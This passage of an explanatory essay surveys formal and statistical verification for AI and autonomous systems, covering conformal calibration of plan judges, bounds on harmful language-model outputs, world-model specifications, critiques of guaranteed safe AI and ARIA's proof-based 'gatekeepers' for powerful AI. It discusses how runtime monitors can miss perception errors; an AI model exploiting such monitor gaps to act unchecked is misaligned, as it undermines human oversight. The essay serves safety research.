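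The training labels come from a model checker, a program that tests every possible run of a plan against a rule in temporal logic. Yang and colleagues trained their system on 400 plans and 15 rules, and calibrated it on another 400 samples. For a new plan, the system finds the nearer of two cluster centres and selects the calibration samples that are at least as close to that centre as the new plan is. Its "guarantee" is the share of these samples that belong to that cluster.

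In one test, o1-mini classified a plan for crossing an intersection as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The plan was 1.10 from the centre of the "wrong" cluster and 1.25 from the centre of the other, and the system estimated a 97.1% chance that this classification was wrong. The model checker confirmed the error. Across 40 plans and five rules for each type of robot, accuracy was at least 95% in the driving simulator and on a similar ground robot, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone.

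These results are good for a system that calibrates in a quarter of a second, but "guarantee" is a strong word for them. The 97.1% is an estimate without a margin of error. If it came from 97 matches in 100 nearby samples, the true figure could be as low as about 92% at 95% confidence. The estimate also averages over samples nearer to the centre than the plan is, which may be easier cases. Calibration assumes that new plans come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the theorem doesn't cover the results for the legged robot and the drone, though they are encouraging.

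A larger gap concerns the predicate `pedestrian`. *RepV* defines a plan as "safe" if the language model and the model checker agree about it, even if they agree that it breaks the rule. Both treat the output of the software call `pedestrian_observed()` as correct, so an engineer would have to measure the detector's miss rate separately and account for it.

Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The predicate `harmful` comes from an oracle, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their main method searches the tree of possible answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. This total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

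A direction in activation space that is supposed to represent harmfulness guides the search. If that direction means something else, the search takes longer and finds less, but the limit is still correct because the oracle evaluates every answer. This is a sensible way to use a feature whose meaning is uncertain, though the limit depends on the oracle's definition of harmful.

Physical quantities are easier to handle. If a network estimates a car's position, engineers can measure its error in metres and use conformal prediction to bound future errors. For example, if the 95th smallest of 99 measured errors is 0.4 metres, the next error will be at most 0.4 metres with at least 95% probability, provided it comes from the same distribution. A verifier can then check every position within 0.4 metres of the estimate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification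 of Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents these bounds as an "interface" between perception and proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) tightens them by dividing the system's possible states into regions with separate bounds, since a network may estimate position well in one region and badly in another.

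### Specifications about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing specifications in terms of a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI.

In a suitable world model, `pedestrian` is a defined variable. Each state might list the people near the road with their positions and speeds, and the specification might require the car to stay two metres from everyone on the list whenever it moves. Every predicate then has as definite an extension as "invalid memory access" has in a model of a processor.

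This works only if people wrote or audited the variables. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and the lowest rank that has a model is a trained black-box simulator. The simulator's states are unnamed numbers, so `pedestrian` would need a grounding map there too. They rank specifications similarly, on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 4 uses logic at the top and neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states, much like existing concept-based tools.

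Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a whole set of behaviours, instead of predicting what each person will do, and that the specification be checked for every one. For example, if no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second and the car needs 2 seconds to stop, anyone more than 6 metres from its path can't reach it in time to be hit. The same method could cover the child behind the van by treating every hidden space as possibly occupied. The car's safety would then no longer depend on recognising a hidden child, but it would drive slowly past every parked van.

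### Does the problem just move?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time working out directly which threats matter and why.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, not the landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification would leave about 80% of the risk. He also points out that a proof about the physical world needs accurate data about the world's initial state.

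*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true without giving the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge.

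The reply gives an example of replacing a vague predicate with a stricter, defined one. One could prove that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, instead of proving that the virus is harmless. This stricter test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body. The reply concedes that the approach suits chatbots badly, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language.

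The critics are right that the problem moves, but the new problem may be easier to handle. An engineer can measure how often a perception system puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, but no measurement shows what an undefined predicate means. A monitor can also miss perception errors. If the camera doesn't register a child, the model predicts an empty road and the sensors report one, so the monitor detects nothing wrong.

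Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) illustrate both points in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They had language models write small simulated worlds as code, and accepted a program only if it ran and kept certain conditions true. In the main experiments, the accepted programs reproduced the correct sequence of states in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step did so in none. When a weaker model wrote the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was correct in all cases. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the specification and to perception, which they leave out of their experiments.

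### Where the programme stands in 2026

The main public funder of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to build "gatekeepers", systems that let a powerful AI act only when a proof shows that the action is safe enough. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in training special ones for the purpose. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

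By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

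Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because its predicates already have definitions. Starting there also means that we will learn little about `pedestrian` from the programme's first results. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine both.

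### What each route assumes

| Route | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Check every remaining mapping | The intended mapping is in the set | The rule holds under the intended mapping |
| Prove the rule for one mapping and measure its errors | Correct labels, independent samples, no shift in distribution | A limit on how often the real rule fails, at a stated confidence |
| Calibrate a learned judge, as in RepV | New plans resemble the calibration plans, and the detector is right | An estimate of how often the judge agrees with a model checker |
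| State the rule over a world model | The model allows for everything that can happen, and perception supplies the right starting state | The rule holds in the world, within those assumptions |

An engineer can combine these routes by adding the probabilities that their assumptions fail. Suppose a proof shows that the car never hits anyone on its list of pedestrians, as long as the world behaves as the model allows. The probability of a collision on a given trip is then at most the probability that perception leaves someone off the list or misplaces them, plus the probability that the world does something the model excludes. Test drives can estimate the first probability. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to use an estimate of the second, once one is available. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability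 at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 90%.
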